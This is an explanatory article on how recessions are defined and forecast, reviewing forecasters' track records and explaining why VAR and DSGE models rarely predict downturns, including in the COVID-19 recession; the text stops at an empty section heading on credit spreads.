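# Why macroeconomic models miss recessions, and how forecasters did in the COVID-19 downturn

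## What is a recession, and how is one forecast?

A recession is a broad fall in a country's economic activity. Firms sell and produce less, people lose their jobs, and incomes drop. The decline affects most industries at once and usually lasts several months or longer. Economies grow in most years. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) counted 153 recession years among 1,306 yearly observations from 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, or about 12%.

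Governments, central banks and businesses want to know about a recession in advance because the remedies are slow. A cut in interest rates, for example, takes many months to affect hiring and investment. Economists therefore constantly make forecasts with elaborate mathematical models, but they have rarely predicted a recession before it started. The most extreme recent case is the recession of 2020, which began when the COVID-19 pandemic shut down much of ordinary life. It is also an unusual case for judging forecasters, since few people expect economists to predict a pandemic.

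To judge the record at all, one has to settle what counts as a recession and what counts as having forecast it.

### Growth and annual rates

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services a country produces, less the value of those it uses up in producing them. Real GDP growth is the change in GDP after removing the effect of price changes. If a country makes exactly what it made last year and sells it for 3% more, its real growth is zero. Most forecasts that economists later check against a recession are forecasts of real GDP growth.

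The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's output figures, publishes each quarter's growth at an annual rate, meaning the change that would result if the quarter's pace continued for four quarters. It divides the quarter's output by the previous quarter's, raises the result to the fourth power and subtracts one. In the agency's own example, output rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 1.0% in the quarter and 4.0% at an annual rate.

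With small changes this is harmless. With large ones it can badly mislead a reader who doesn't know the convention. Suppose output falls by 9% in a single quarter, so that 0.91 of it remains:

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.686, and 0.686 − 1 = −0.314

The headline is then a fall of about 31% at an annual rate, although the economy has shrunk by 9%. (It is 31% and not four times nine, 36%, because each further 9% comes off a smaller total.)

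US output fell at an annual rate of 28.0% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at an annual rate of 34.9% in the third, according to the December 2025 version of *Real Gross Domestic Product* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Without compounding, those changes were a fall of about 7.9% and a rise of about 7.8%, so output was still about 0.7% below its first-quarter level, even though the annual rates seem to show a net gain. Most other countries publish the plain quarterly change, so a US report of 2% growth and a British report of 0.5% describe the same pace, as Financial Advisor's *No, GDP Isn't Really Going to Shrink 30%* points out.

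### Three definitions of a recession

The simplest definition of a recession is a calendar year in which real GDP fell. An and colleagues use it for their 153 recessions. It suits their study because it works for any country with annual accounts and the forecasts they examine are for calendar years. But it is crude, because it can miss a slump that begins late in one year and ends early in the next if GDP doesn't fall in either year as a whole.

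Newspapers tend to define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, almost all advanced countries use this rule, with the United States and Japan as the exceptions. The rule is quick and anyone can apply it, but when GDP growth is close to zero, a small revision can change the result. For two years the US accounts showed output falling in both the first and the second quarter of 2022, which met the rule. Then BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) revised the second quarter from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.3%, both at annual rates, so the two quarters no longer met the rule.

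Neither rule is official in the United States. As BEA explains, the official decision belongs to a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organization. The committee identifies the month when activity peaked and the month when it reached its trough, and the recession is the period between them. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* sets out three criteria: the decline must be deep enough, spread widely enough across the economy, and last more than a few months. An extreme reading on one criterion can partly make up for a weak reading on another, which is how the two-month collapse of February to April 2020 qualified. The committee looks at monthly figures for employment, personal income, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, with no fixed weights. It separately dates peaks and troughs by quarter, and for these it also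 consults GDP and a related measure that adds up the nation's incomes.

The definitions disagree more often than they agree when applied to these four American episodes. The table's annual growth rates for 2001, 2008 and 2009 are calculated from the quarterly FRED figures.

| Episode | A calendar year of falling output | Two falling quarters in a row | NBER recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | No (about +1.0%) | No | Yes, March to November 2001 |
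| 2007–09 | Only 2009 (about −2.6%); 2008 was about +0.1% | Yes, from the third quarter of 2008 | Yes, December 2007 to June 2009 |
| 2020 | Yes (−2.2%) | Yes, first and second quarters | Yes, February to April 2020 |
| 2022 | No (+2.5%) | Yes until September 2024, then no | No |

So a forecaster who predicted 1% growth for 2001 would have been exactly right about the year's growth and still have missed an NBER recession. But the choice of definition may matter less for judging forecasters overall than it appears from the table. An and colleagues mention that Loungani and others had earlier studied a smaller set of countries, dating recessions from quarterly data by a more elaborate method, and reached much the same assessment of the forecasters.

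The NBER committee announces the dates of peaks and troughs between four and 21 months after they occur. The members wait until they have no doubt that a peak or trough occurred, and they have not had to change a date since the committee began work in 1978. The committee announced the peak of December 2007 on December 1, 2008, so throughout the autumn of 2008, as banks were failing, no official body had yet said that the country was in a recession. Two of the six recessions since 1980, those of 1990–91 and 2020, had already ended when the committee announced that they had begun. It announced the start of the 2001 recession in what turned out to be that recession's last month.

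### Who forecasts, and with what

Private forecasters work at banks, consultancies, large companies and universities, and most of what researchers know about their record comes from surveys. The firm Consensus Economics polls them every month for a large group of countries. Forecasts of a given year's growth run from January of the previous year to December of that year, so each year gets 24 monthly forecasts. The average across forecasters is the consensus forecast, and the change from one forecast to the next is a forecast revision.

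The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly survey covering the United States. Its panel has averaged around 40 anonymous members, according to *Surveys of Professionals*, a Cleveland Fed working paper. Panelists wait for the first official GDP report and then have about a week to reply, and the bank publishes the results roughly two weeks after that report (Croushore and Stark, 2019).

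Official bodies also make forecasts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts for most of the world every April and October. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, write forecasts for the officials who set interest rates, in a confidential document called the Tealbook. The Fed releases it after about five years, so the staff's forecasts from 2020 became public only in January 2026. Central banks also draw up scenarios, which are projections of what would happen under certain assumptions, not necessarily the most likely ones. In hindsight, people can easily mistake a pessimistic scenario for a forecast.

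Forecasters can choose from several kinds of model. A vector autoregression, or VAR, is a statistical model that predicts several economic series, such as output, prices and interest rates, from their recent values. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, or DSGE model, starts from theory. Economists write down how they assume households, firms and policymakers make choices, then work out how the whole economy would behave.

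A nowcast is an estimate of the current or just-ended quarter. Nowcasts are useful because the first official GDP figure appears only near the end of the month after the quarter closes, while monthly data on jobs and sales start arriving weeks earlier. Some models don't forecast growth and give only the probability of a recession within, for example, the coming year. These models often use the term spread, which is the interest rate on long-term government debt minus the rate on short-term debt.

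Hardly anyone publishes the unadjusted output of such a model, however. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a survey like the Philadelphia one for the euro area, and in autumn 2008 it asked its panel how they made their forecasts. *Results of a special questionnaire for participants in the ECB Survey* reports that they widely used both theory-based and statistical models, but that judgement also played a key role. When the ECB repeated the exercise in 2018, it found that forecasters often ran several models, since one may be better for inflation and another for growth, then checked them against each other and applied their own expertise (ECB, 2019).

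This makes the surveys an imperfect test of any model. If a bank's economist forecasts 2% growth and a recession follows, the model may have given 2%, or it may have given −1% and the economist didn't believe it. The published number would be the same either way. Testing the model itself requires running it without the economist's adjustments, and for many past forecasts nobody did this, or at least nobody kept the results.

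### What counts as having forecast a recession

Most published forecasts are point forecasts, which give a single number, usually the average of the outcomes the forecaster thinks possible. A density forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome. The difference matters for recessions because a point forecast can leave out the risk of one. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the economy grows by 2.5% next year and a 20% chance that it shrinks by 2%. The average is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6, so the point forecast is growth of 1.6%. A density forecast would also show the 20% chance of recession. If a recession then comes, the forecaster may not have made a mistake. Finding out would require comparing many such forecasts with how often recessions followed.

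The ECB's panelists give forecasts of both kinds. Their answers in 2008 suggest that they rely on judgement most for the probabilities, so a survey's estimate of recession risk may depend less on models than its growth forecast does.

One way to score a point forecast is by its forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast. A forecast of 3% growth followed by a 2% fall gives an error of −5 percentage points. Another way is to check only whether the forecast had the right sign. A miss is then a recession that happened when growth was forecast, and a false alarm is a predicted recession that did not happen.

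Counting misses and false alarms is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of the error and the date of the forecast. A forecast of −0.1% growth counts as a success if the economy then shrinks by 6%, but as a false alarm if it grows by 0.1%, an error of only 0.2 percentage points. An and colleagues note that many of the false alarms in their data are near-misses like this. Most of the damage has usually been done by October of a recession year, so a forecaster who recognizes the recession then gives little warning.

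A fair test gives the forecaster or model only real-time data, the figures available on the day of the forecast, before later corrections. BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's growth in the three months after it ends. Between 1996 and 2022, the first and third differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points at annual rates. Later updates revise figures going back years. Growth in the second quarter of 2020 was −29.9% in a chart from BEA (2023), but had been revised to −28.0% by December 2025. A forecast of a two-quarter recession in early 2022 matched BEA's figures until September 2024, when a revision made it wrong. That could in principle change again, because BEA (2026) has reopened every quarter from 2021 on.

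Finally, the overall success rate can be misleading. In a hypothetical century with ten recession years, one forecaster predicts growth every year and another predicts a recession 14 times.

| Forecaster | Recessions caught | Misses | False alarms | Growth years called correctly | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts growth | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Sometimes forecasts recession | 6 | 4 | 8 | 82 | 88% |

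By the last column, the first forecaster is better, despite never predicting a recession. The second warned of six of the ten recessions but also raised eight false alarms, so it does less harm overall if a miss is more than 8/6, or one and a third, times as harmful as a false alarm. A government that fears mass unemployment might put the ratio far higher, but an investor who sells everything at each alarm might not.

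Every model that gives a probability of recession has the same trade-off, because someone has to choose how high the probability must be to count as an alarm. A 50% cut-off produces few false alarms but misses many recessions. Lowering it to 20% catches more recessions but produces more false alarms, although the model itself is no better or worse.

Real forecasters' results have been close to those in the first row. In the data of An and colleagues, the consensus forecast made in April for the following year correctly predicted whether the economy would grow or shrink in 1,150 of 1,306 cases (88.1%). Forecasting growth for every country in every year would have been right in 1,153 cases (88.3%).

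## How often have recessions been forecast in advance?

The consensus forecast did no better than always predicting growth because it almost always predicted growth. In April of the year before, it showed output falling in only five of the 153 recession years that An and colleagues counted. It also showed a fall in eight years when output grew, so its warnings were wrong more often than right.

Forecasters learned as time passed. The table shows forecasts for the same years made at four dates. The mean error, in percentage points, covers only the 153 recession years, and a negative number means that forecasters expected too much growth. The false alarms come from the other 1,153 years.

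| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, consensus | Recessions missed, IMF | False alarms, consensus | False alarms, IMF | Mean error, consensus | Mean error, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 | 8 | 14 | −5.85 | −5.85 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 | 18 | 11 | −4.82 | −5.15 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 72 | 27 | 24 | −2.01 | −1.94 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 40 | 33 | 27 | −0.41 | −0.52 |

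The earliest forecasts averaged about 3% growth, so an error of −5.85 points means that output fell by nearly 3%. Six months later, forecasters had lowered their forecasts by only about one point. They made most of the correction over the following winter, and by April of the recession year the average forecast was for a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred. The consensus forecast that April was still for growth in 69 of the 153 recessions, and in October it was still for growth in 35.

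Forecasters did somewhat better from 2008 on. An and colleagues found that consensus forecasts made in April of the preceding year predicted none of the 70 recessions before 2008 and five of the 83 from 2008 on. They call the later group "post-Great Recession", but it includes 49 recessions from 2008 and 2009. In a VoxEU column covering more countries, Ahir and Loungani found that forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09 by September of the preceding year. So the five that An and colleagues counted as predicted presumably all come from 2010 to 2014, when there were 34 recessions in their data.

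The improvement was larger for forecasts made in April of the recession year, when forecasters missed 24 of 83 recessions, down from 45 of 70. That isn't much of an achievement, because 40 of the 83 recessions were in 2009, and the worldwide slump was already major news by that April.

### Older and wider counts

Loungani (2000), in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*, examined forecasts from 1989 to 1998 and concluded that "the record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished". Loungani and Trehan (2002), in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, used data through 1999 and counted 72 recession years in 63 countries. In April of the year before, the consensus forecast was for growth in 70 of the 72, and in October it was still for growth in 68. By October of the recession year itself, it was for a recession in 50.

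Popular versions of these numbers often get the dates wrong. Loungani (2000) wrote in a newspaper column, *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions*, that two months before each recession began, about a quarter of the forecasts still showed growth. Taken literally, this means forecasters predicted three-quarters of recessions before they started, which would be an excellent record. Loungani was apparently describing forecasts made about two months before the end of the recession year, like the October forecasts that Loungani and Trehan report. EconoSpeak's *Irrational Exuberance of Economists?* (2008) quotes an August 2008 magazine article that repeats the column's looser wording.

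The widest count, which covers only the IMF, comes from Andrew Brigden, chief economist at the London firm Fathom Consulting. He found that the IMF had predicted four of the 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the preceding year, and 111 by the spring of the year of the downturn, according to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019).

None of these counts includes 2020, which would add many misses. In August 2019, the SPF panel expected the US economy to grow by 1.9% in 2020, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Weaker Outlook for Near-Term Growth* (2019), but output fell by 2.2%.

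### The IMF and private forecasters

Economists at the IMF do no better than economists at banks, and the two groups make similar errors. Across all years in An and colleagues' data, the correlation between the IMF's errors and those of the consensus is above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

The three economists also compared the two sources' errors country by country. For forecasts made in October for the following year, the consensus was more accurate in 47 countries and the IMF in 16. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the consensus was clearly more accurate in 14 countries and the IMF in three. In advanced economies the IMF's April forecasts were slightly more accurate than the consensus, and in emerging economies the consensus was usually more accurate. Ahir and Loungani also found a close match between the consensus and the forecasts of the OECD, an organization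 of mostly rich countries.

Loungani suggests that private and official forecasters draw on each other's work, and that in many countries both rely heavily on the government's own forecast. If so, their failures are not independent, and their agreement is weak evidence of how hard recessions are to predict.

### Is a year of falling output a fair target?

Some of the 153 recessions were very shallow. An and colleagues list the size of each one. Output fell by less than 1% in 48 of them, including 25 in which it fell by 0.5% or less. They list a fall of 0.3% for the United States in 2008, which later revisions have turned into slight growth.

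Even if mild recessions are excluded, the consensus forecast can have predicted at most five of the remaining 105, in which output fell by 1% or more. The forecasts were also usually well above zero, averaging about 3% growth, so even a 0.1% fall in output would have been about three percentage points below the average forecast.

The calendar-year rule also leaves out many recessions in rich countries, such as the American one of 2001. In *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, Loungani and Tamirisa (2009) dated recessions from quarterly figures where available and counted every year with at least one quarter of recession. Annual growth in the recession years of advanced economies was positive on average. Forecasters overestimated it by about 1.3 percentage points on average, which looks more like underestimating a slowdown than missing a collapse in output.

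Picking out recession years afterwards also biases a study. Forecasts for years when growth turned out badly will be too high on average, even if forecasters are neither optimistic nor pessimistic over the long run. A useful check is to pick out good years too, as An and colleagues did with 175 booms. They define a boom as a year when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average (a standard deviation measures how much growth typically varies from year to year).

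Forecasters missed the booms as well. They started from an ordinary forecast, raised it slowly from about the middle of the previous year, and were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. But in recession years, their forecasts were essentially correct by December. Forecasters expect something close to a normal year before both booms and recessions, so optimism alone doesn't seem to explain their errors.

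### The few successes

A correct recession forecast is less impressive if the economy is already shrinking when the forecaster makes it. Most known successes seem to be of this kind.

Loungani and Trehan found only two successes, Russia and Ukraine in 1996, where output had been falling since the Soviet Union broke up. Neither is among the 153 recessions that An and colleagues studied, so they find no successes before 2008. According to Ahir and Loungani's VoxEU column, the consensus forecast in September 2009 was that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and it was right about three. The column doesn't name them, but in An and colleagues' smaller sample only Greece, Romania and Venezuela had a recession in 2010, and all three had been in recession in 2009.

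The IMF's record suggests the same. Brigden counts four successful forecasts made in April of the year before, for Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru. An and colleagues count six at the same date, but their sample includes none of those three countries. The two counts are consistent if Brigden counted each slump only once, in its first year. All six successes would then have been for the second or later years of slumps that had already begun. Data revisions might also explain part of the difference.

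Even so, forecasters usually fail to predict that an existing slump will continue. In *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, An and Loungani (2020) examined 436 recessions between 1990 and 2019, of which 145 lasted into a second year. In April of the first year, the IMF had predicted a second year of falling output in only 13 of those 145 cases. By October, that number had risen to 31. In October of the second year, the IMF still expected growth that year in 61 of the 145.

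The errors were also large. In the 132 cases that the IMF got wrong in the first April, growth was on average 8.4 percentage points below the forecast. An and Loungani could compare the IMF with the consensus for 42 two-year recessions. By the first April, the IMF had forecast six of them and the consensus had forecast one.

Predicting a recovery every time is still a sensible strategy, because two-thirds of the 436 recessions ended within a year. Loungani and Trehan found that forecasts for industrialized countries made at the start of a recovery year were off by only about 0.3 points, compared with almost two points at the start of a recession year. But An and Loungani found little evidence that forecasters knew which recessions would end within a year.

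### Before the American recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007–09

The United States alone has had too few recessions for firm statistics, but its forecasts are much more detailed. The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) has collected forecasts for individual quarters since 1968. BNP Paribas calculated that for quarters in which the country was in recession, 89% of the forecasts made four quarters earlier were too optimistic, as were 70% of those made one quarter earlier.

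According to Loungani and Trehan, the consensus forecast in January 1990 was that the US economy would grow by 2.5% in 1991, and the forecast stayed above 2% until Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. A recession had begun in July. In late August Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that people who believed the country was already in recession were "reasonably certain to be wrong". A September report on the Minneapolis Fed's website (1990) describes a panel of 21 forecasters whose median forecast for 1991 was growth of 1.9%. Only a handful of them expected output to shrink for two or three quarters.

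Other economists were quicker to see the recession. Just after the invasion, 45% of those surveyed by the National Association for Business Economics (NABE) thought that one had begun or was about to. By November, only 15% still expected the economy to avoid one, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Recession Here but Won't Last Long, Forecasters Say*. Respondents also correctly expected the recession to be over by the first quarter of 1991.

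The 2001 recession began in March. In February, SPF panelists put the chance that output would fall in the next quarter at 32%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*, which was a warning but not a forecast of recession. Loungani and Trehan, writing a year later, were inclined to excuse forecasters because GDP at that time appeared not to have started falling until the third quarter, and might not have fallen without the September 11 attacks. But by NBER's dates, the recession had started six months before the attacks.

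Before the recession that began in December 2007, forecasters knew a recession was possible but thought the economy would probably avoid one. NABE's panel that November expected 2.5% growth in 2008. About three-fifths of its members put the odds of a recession within a year below one in three, and about one in five put them above 50%, according to the Sun Journal (2007). A group that met at the Chicago Fed on November 30 also expected 2.5% growth.

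By February 2008 the SPF panelists had cut their growth forecast for the year from 2.5% to 1.8%. The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* reported that they expected output to grow at an annual rate of 0.7% in the current quarter but gave a 47% probability that it was falling. They still forecast growth in every quarter of the year.

Loungani and Tamirisa show that the consensus growth forecast for 2008 temporarily recovered between May and September. It was still about 1¾% in September, nine months into the recession, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Forecasters did not cut it decisively until the last quarter.

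### The Federal Reserve's own staff

The Federal Reserve's economists recognized the 2008 recession more than eight months before NBER announced it. At the policy meeting of March 18, the staff projected a contraction in the first half of the year, according to minutes quoted in CBS News' *Fed Watch*. The New York Fed's *Blackbook* (2008), a confidential forecast dated four days earlier, describes a mild recession with a recovery in the second half. Both groups were badly wrong about what came next, since the recession was severe and lasted until June 2009.

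The Fed's staff typically seems to recognize a recession early on, but not in advance. Sinclair, Joutz and Stekler (2009), in *Can the Fed Predict the State of the Economy?*, studied the staff's forecasts from late 1965 to 2003 in the Greenbook, the forerunner of the Tealbook. Using the last forecast in each quarter, they tested whether knowing that a quarter fell in a recession would have improved the staff's forecast of its growth. If the staff had fully allowed for the recession, this knowledge would not have helped.

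For the current quarter it was close to useless. The effect was small enough to be chance. For the next quarter the economists estimated this equation, with growth at annual rates:

actual growth = 1.916 + 0.549 × forecast − 3.744 (the last term only in a recession)

If the staff forecast 2% growth for the coming quarter, the equation gives actual growth of about 3.0% in an expansion and about -0.7% in a recession. They could make the same forecast in either case, so they evidently couldn't tell one quarter ahead which it would be. They learned quickly once the quarter began, and by its end they had lowered their forecasts for recession quarters by about 1.6 points on average.

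That speed may once have been the staff's main advantage. Earlier research had found that, before the early 1990s, the Fed forecast output better than private forecasters did. *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions* attributes this lead to recessions and finds that it disappears when they are excluded. But recognizing a recession a few weeks or months sooner than private forecasters is different from predicting it before it begins.

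### Do forecasters at least sense trouble?

In 134 of the 153 recessions An and colleagues studied, forecasters lowered their forecast between April and October of the year before the recession. In 147, they lowered it over the following winter. An and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasters notice bad news but respond too weakly to it, typically following one cut with another.

Those early cuts would have been of little use to readers, however, because forecasters also lower their forecasts in ordinary years. If they had done so between April and October in 40% of the 1,153 years without a recession, those 461 false alarms would have outnumbered the 134 cuts that came before a recession, and fewer than a quarter of all cuts would have been followed by one. The size of a cut is more informative. On average, forecasts for recession years begin to fall below the usual path around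 the middle of the previous year.

The SPF's probabilities are better evidence that forecasters have useful information about recessions. *Are We in a Recession?* (Scavette, 2014) compares NBER's dates with the probability that panelists gave, about halfway through each quarter, that output was falling in that quarter. From late 1968 to early 2014, this probability averaged 60% in recession quarters and 12% in others. The panel put it at 20% or less in 131 quarters, none of which was in a recession.

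Scavette then used a statistical model to turn the probabilities into a yes or no. The best cutoff was about 48%, which correctly identified 19 of the 29 recession quarters and raised five false alarms in the 153 other quarters. The first quarter of 2008, at 47.3%, was just below the cutoff. This is a decent record, but it somewhat overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because Scavette chose the cutoff using the same quarters on which it was tested. The probabilities are also for the quarter in which the panelists were answering. Panelists are much less sure about the quarter ahead, and one of their highest readings for it, 47.2% in late 2022 according to Yardeni QuickTakes, was not followed by a recession.

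### Did anyone call 2008?

Some people did forecast the recession that began in December 2007. The best known is Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University who warned in 2006 that a housing bust would cause a deep American recession. If one in five of NABE's panelists thought a recession more likely than not in November 2007, a typical panel of 50 would have included ten people who could later say they had seen it coming a month before it began.

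With so many forecasters, someone will nearly always have been right. If 50 forecasters each predicted a recession at random in one year out of ten, the chance that at least one of them would predict any given recession is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The chance that at least one would predict two recessions in a row is still about 39%, and that person would probably become famous. Real forecasters copy one another, so the true odds differ, but a correct prediction by one person out of many is weak evidence of skill.

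In a NABE survey that Bloomberg News reported in April 2019, 42% of members expected a US recession to begin in 2020. One began that February because of a virus that was unknown at the time of the survey, so those economists were right about the year but presumably not about the cause.

Roubini deserves more credit than that for his warning, because he described how the recession would come about and the housing bust did come first. How much more credit he deserves depends on how many of his other warnings were false alarms.

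## Why does a standard model so rarely forecast a recession?

Models have rarely forecast a recession in advance, even in tests where economists did not adjust the results. Such tests are needed because published forecasts mix models with judgement, and the judgement could have caused the misses of 1990, 2001 and 2008. Much of the reason models miss recessions is arithmetic, which applies to almost every model in common use and would apply even to one that described the economy perfectly.

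### How a VAR makes a forecast

Ho (2021), in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent*, writes the vector autoregression (VAR) in one line:

X(t) = B X(t−1) + C e(t)

X(t) is a list of figures for the economy in period t, such as output growth, inflation and interest rates. Each is measured as a distance from its normal level, so zero means normal. B is a table of numbers that sets how much of the previous period's situation carries over into this one. The shocks, e(t), are the changes that the model does not explain from past figures, and C sets how strongly each shock moves each figure.

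Nobody knows next quarter's shocks, but good and bad ones are equally likely and they average zero. The best single guess is therefore zero, and the forecast for next quarter is B X(t). The forecast for the quarter after that multiplies by B again, so for h quarters ahead it is B^h X(t). In a stable model, repeated multiplication by B shrinks the figures towards zero. Whatever the economy is doing now, the model forecasts an eventual return to normal, and B determines the path. (If the normal level itself has changed, that is a separate source of error.)

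An example with one variable and made-up numbers shows how strong this pull is. Suppose growth averages 2.5% at an annual rate, 35% of any deviation carries over to the next quarter, and the shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points:

next quarter's growth = 2.5 + 0.35 × (this quarter's growth − 2.5) + shock

After a normal quarter, the model forecasts growth of 2.5%. Output falls only if the shock is worse than −2.5 points, which happens about 16% of the time. If output has just shrunk at an annual rate of 1%, growth is 3.5 points below average. About 35% of that gap, or 1.2 points, carries over to the next quarter, so the model still forecasts growth of about 1.3%. But the chance of a fall next quarter has nearly doubled, to about 30%, and a second fall would meet the newspapers' two-quarter rule for a recession. The model therefore forecasts growth despite a substantial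 chance of recession.

| Growth this quarter | Forecast for next quarter | Chance that output falls next quarter | Forecast for four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 15.9% | 2.5% |
| −1% | 1.3% | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| −4.6% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 2.4% |
| −8% | −1.2% | 68.1% | 2.3% |

The forecast for next quarter turns negative only when growth this quarter is below about −4.6%, and the forecast for two quarters ahead turns negative only when it is below about −18%. Growth this quarter has little effect on the forecast a year ahead. A quarter at −1% raises the chance of a fall four quarters later from 17.4% to 18.0%.

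Over a thousand quarters, output in this imaginary economy would fall about 175 times, and the model would forecast a fall about four times. It would miss at least 170 of those falls, even though its equation is exactly true and nobody could make a better point forecast from past growth alone. So a long record of misses doesn't by itself prove that a model is wrong.

A density forecast would at least show the risk of a recession. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, describe one from December 2007, when economists at the New York Fed put the probability of falling output in 2008 at roughly 15%. The probability in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was much lower. Adrian and colleagues attribute the difference to the New York Fed's daily contact with bond dealers and its supervision of the largest banks. The New York Fed's probabilities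 came from its staff's judgement rather than a better model.

A VAR with more variables can forecast a recession while output is still growing. Suppose the model also includes the extra interest that risky companies pay, and each point above normal lowers next quarter's growth by two points. If that extra interest is 1.5 points above normal, the forecast drops by three points, from 2.5% to −0.5%. It is hard to find variables that reliably have such an effect, and to measure the effect from a handful of recessions. Ho notes that with six variables and twelve months of past values for each, B has 432 numbers to estimate.

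### What is in a DSGE model

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models fill in many of those numbers from economic theory. The usual benchmark is a model of the US economy that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. Its households decide how much to work, spend and save, and its firms hire workers, rent equipment and set prices. A central bank sets the interest rate by a rule that responds to inflation and output.

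Several features slow the economy's response to events. Prices and wages can be reset only occasionally, households get used to a level of spending, and changing the pace of investment quickly is costly. Seven kinds of shock disturb this economy, including shocks to productivity and government spending. Economists estimate 36 of the model's parameters from seven data series and fix five others in advance (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010, *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*).

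Without shocks, the economy would settle on a path of steady growth, called the steady state. The exact equations are nonlinear, and economists usually replace them with linear approximations that are accurate near the steady state. Computers can solve linear equations quickly, which helps because estimating the model requires solving it many times with different parameters. Even with these approximations, Edge and Gürkaynak needed about two months to estimate the model just over 300 times.

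With this linear approximation, a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect, and a bad shock has the opposite effect of an equally large good one. Such a model can't represent a loss that ruins a bank and starts a panic. A linearized DSGE model is also the VAR equation with restrictions on B and C, as Ho points out, so its forecasts drift back to normal in the same way.

Linear models also show risk poorly. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues explain that these models' margins of error are usually symmetric and stay the same width whatever the state of the financial markets. This is nearly true even of FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model, which has hundreds of equations and is not a DSGE model, because Fed staff usually use it in a linear form.

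### Why finance was missing

The Smets–Wouters model has no financial sector. Households own the equipment and rent it to firms, no bank can fail, and no lender turns a borrower away. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist had already set out a theory in 1999 of how lending could make recessions worse. In their theory, lenders charge firms more when the firms have little wealth relative to what they borrow. If asset prices fall, firms' wealth shrinks, loans become more expensive, firms invest less, and asset prices fall further. Economists call such obstacles to borrowing financial frictions.

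Economists left financial frictions out of their models partly because the frictions seldom improved forecasts. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide compared models with and without financial frictions and found that including them helped in periods of financial distress. The three economists suggest that this may partly explain why such models were neglected before 2008. US output had been unusually steady since the mid-1980s, and a model could explain those years without including banks. But when they combined the two models' forecasts, using weights that could change over time, the model with frictions received a substantial weight even in calm periods, and its weight rose before Lehman Brothers failed.

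### A test in real time

Edge and Gürkaynak tested the Smets–Wouters model against the Fed staff's Greenbook forecasts from 1992 to 2004. For each of 104 Greenbooks, they re-estimated the model using only data available on that date. They did the same with a Bayesian VAR, which uses the same seven series and starts from a prior guess for each coefficient to avoid fitting noise.

The DSGE model had the smallest typical error for output growth at every horizon, up to two years ahead. But all the forecasts were poor. The table shows how much of the variation in actual growth each set of forecasts accounted for, after correcting for any consistent bias (the adjusted R², where 1.00 is perfect).

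| Forecast for | DSGE model | Bayesian VAR | Greenbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Next quarter | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Three quarters ahead | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Five quarters ahead | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Forecasting the same average growth rate every quarter would have been about as accurate as using the DSGE model. That comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because it uses the actual average for the period, which nobody could have known in 1992. Edge and Gürkaynak also discovered too late that their population figures contained artificial jumps, which probably made both models look worse than they were. Neither problem seems large enough to change the result.

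The period included only the mild recession of 2001, so the test provides little evidence about severe recessions. It may not provide much evidence about the quality of the models either. If a central bank offsets every swing in the economy that it can foresee, only unforeseeable ones remain, and a correct model will forecast as badly as a wrong one. Edge and Gürkaynak therefore argue that forecasting is the wrong way to judge a DSGE model, whose main use is to work out what a change in policy would do. This is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help people who want warning of a recession.

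They then extended the test to early 2010, using the Blue Chip survey of about 50 private forecasters in place of the Greenbook, which was still confidential for those years. Four quarters ahead, the DSGE model and the private forecasters made similar forecasts for the last quarter of 2007, the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009. All of them missed the recession and then its severity. As each quarter approached, the private forecasts improved but the models' forecasts did not. Private forecasters could use monthly data and policy news from the current quarter, while the models had only data for earlier quarters. Both models also implied interest rates far below zero, because nothing in a linear model keeps rates from falling that low.

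### Adding credit spreads

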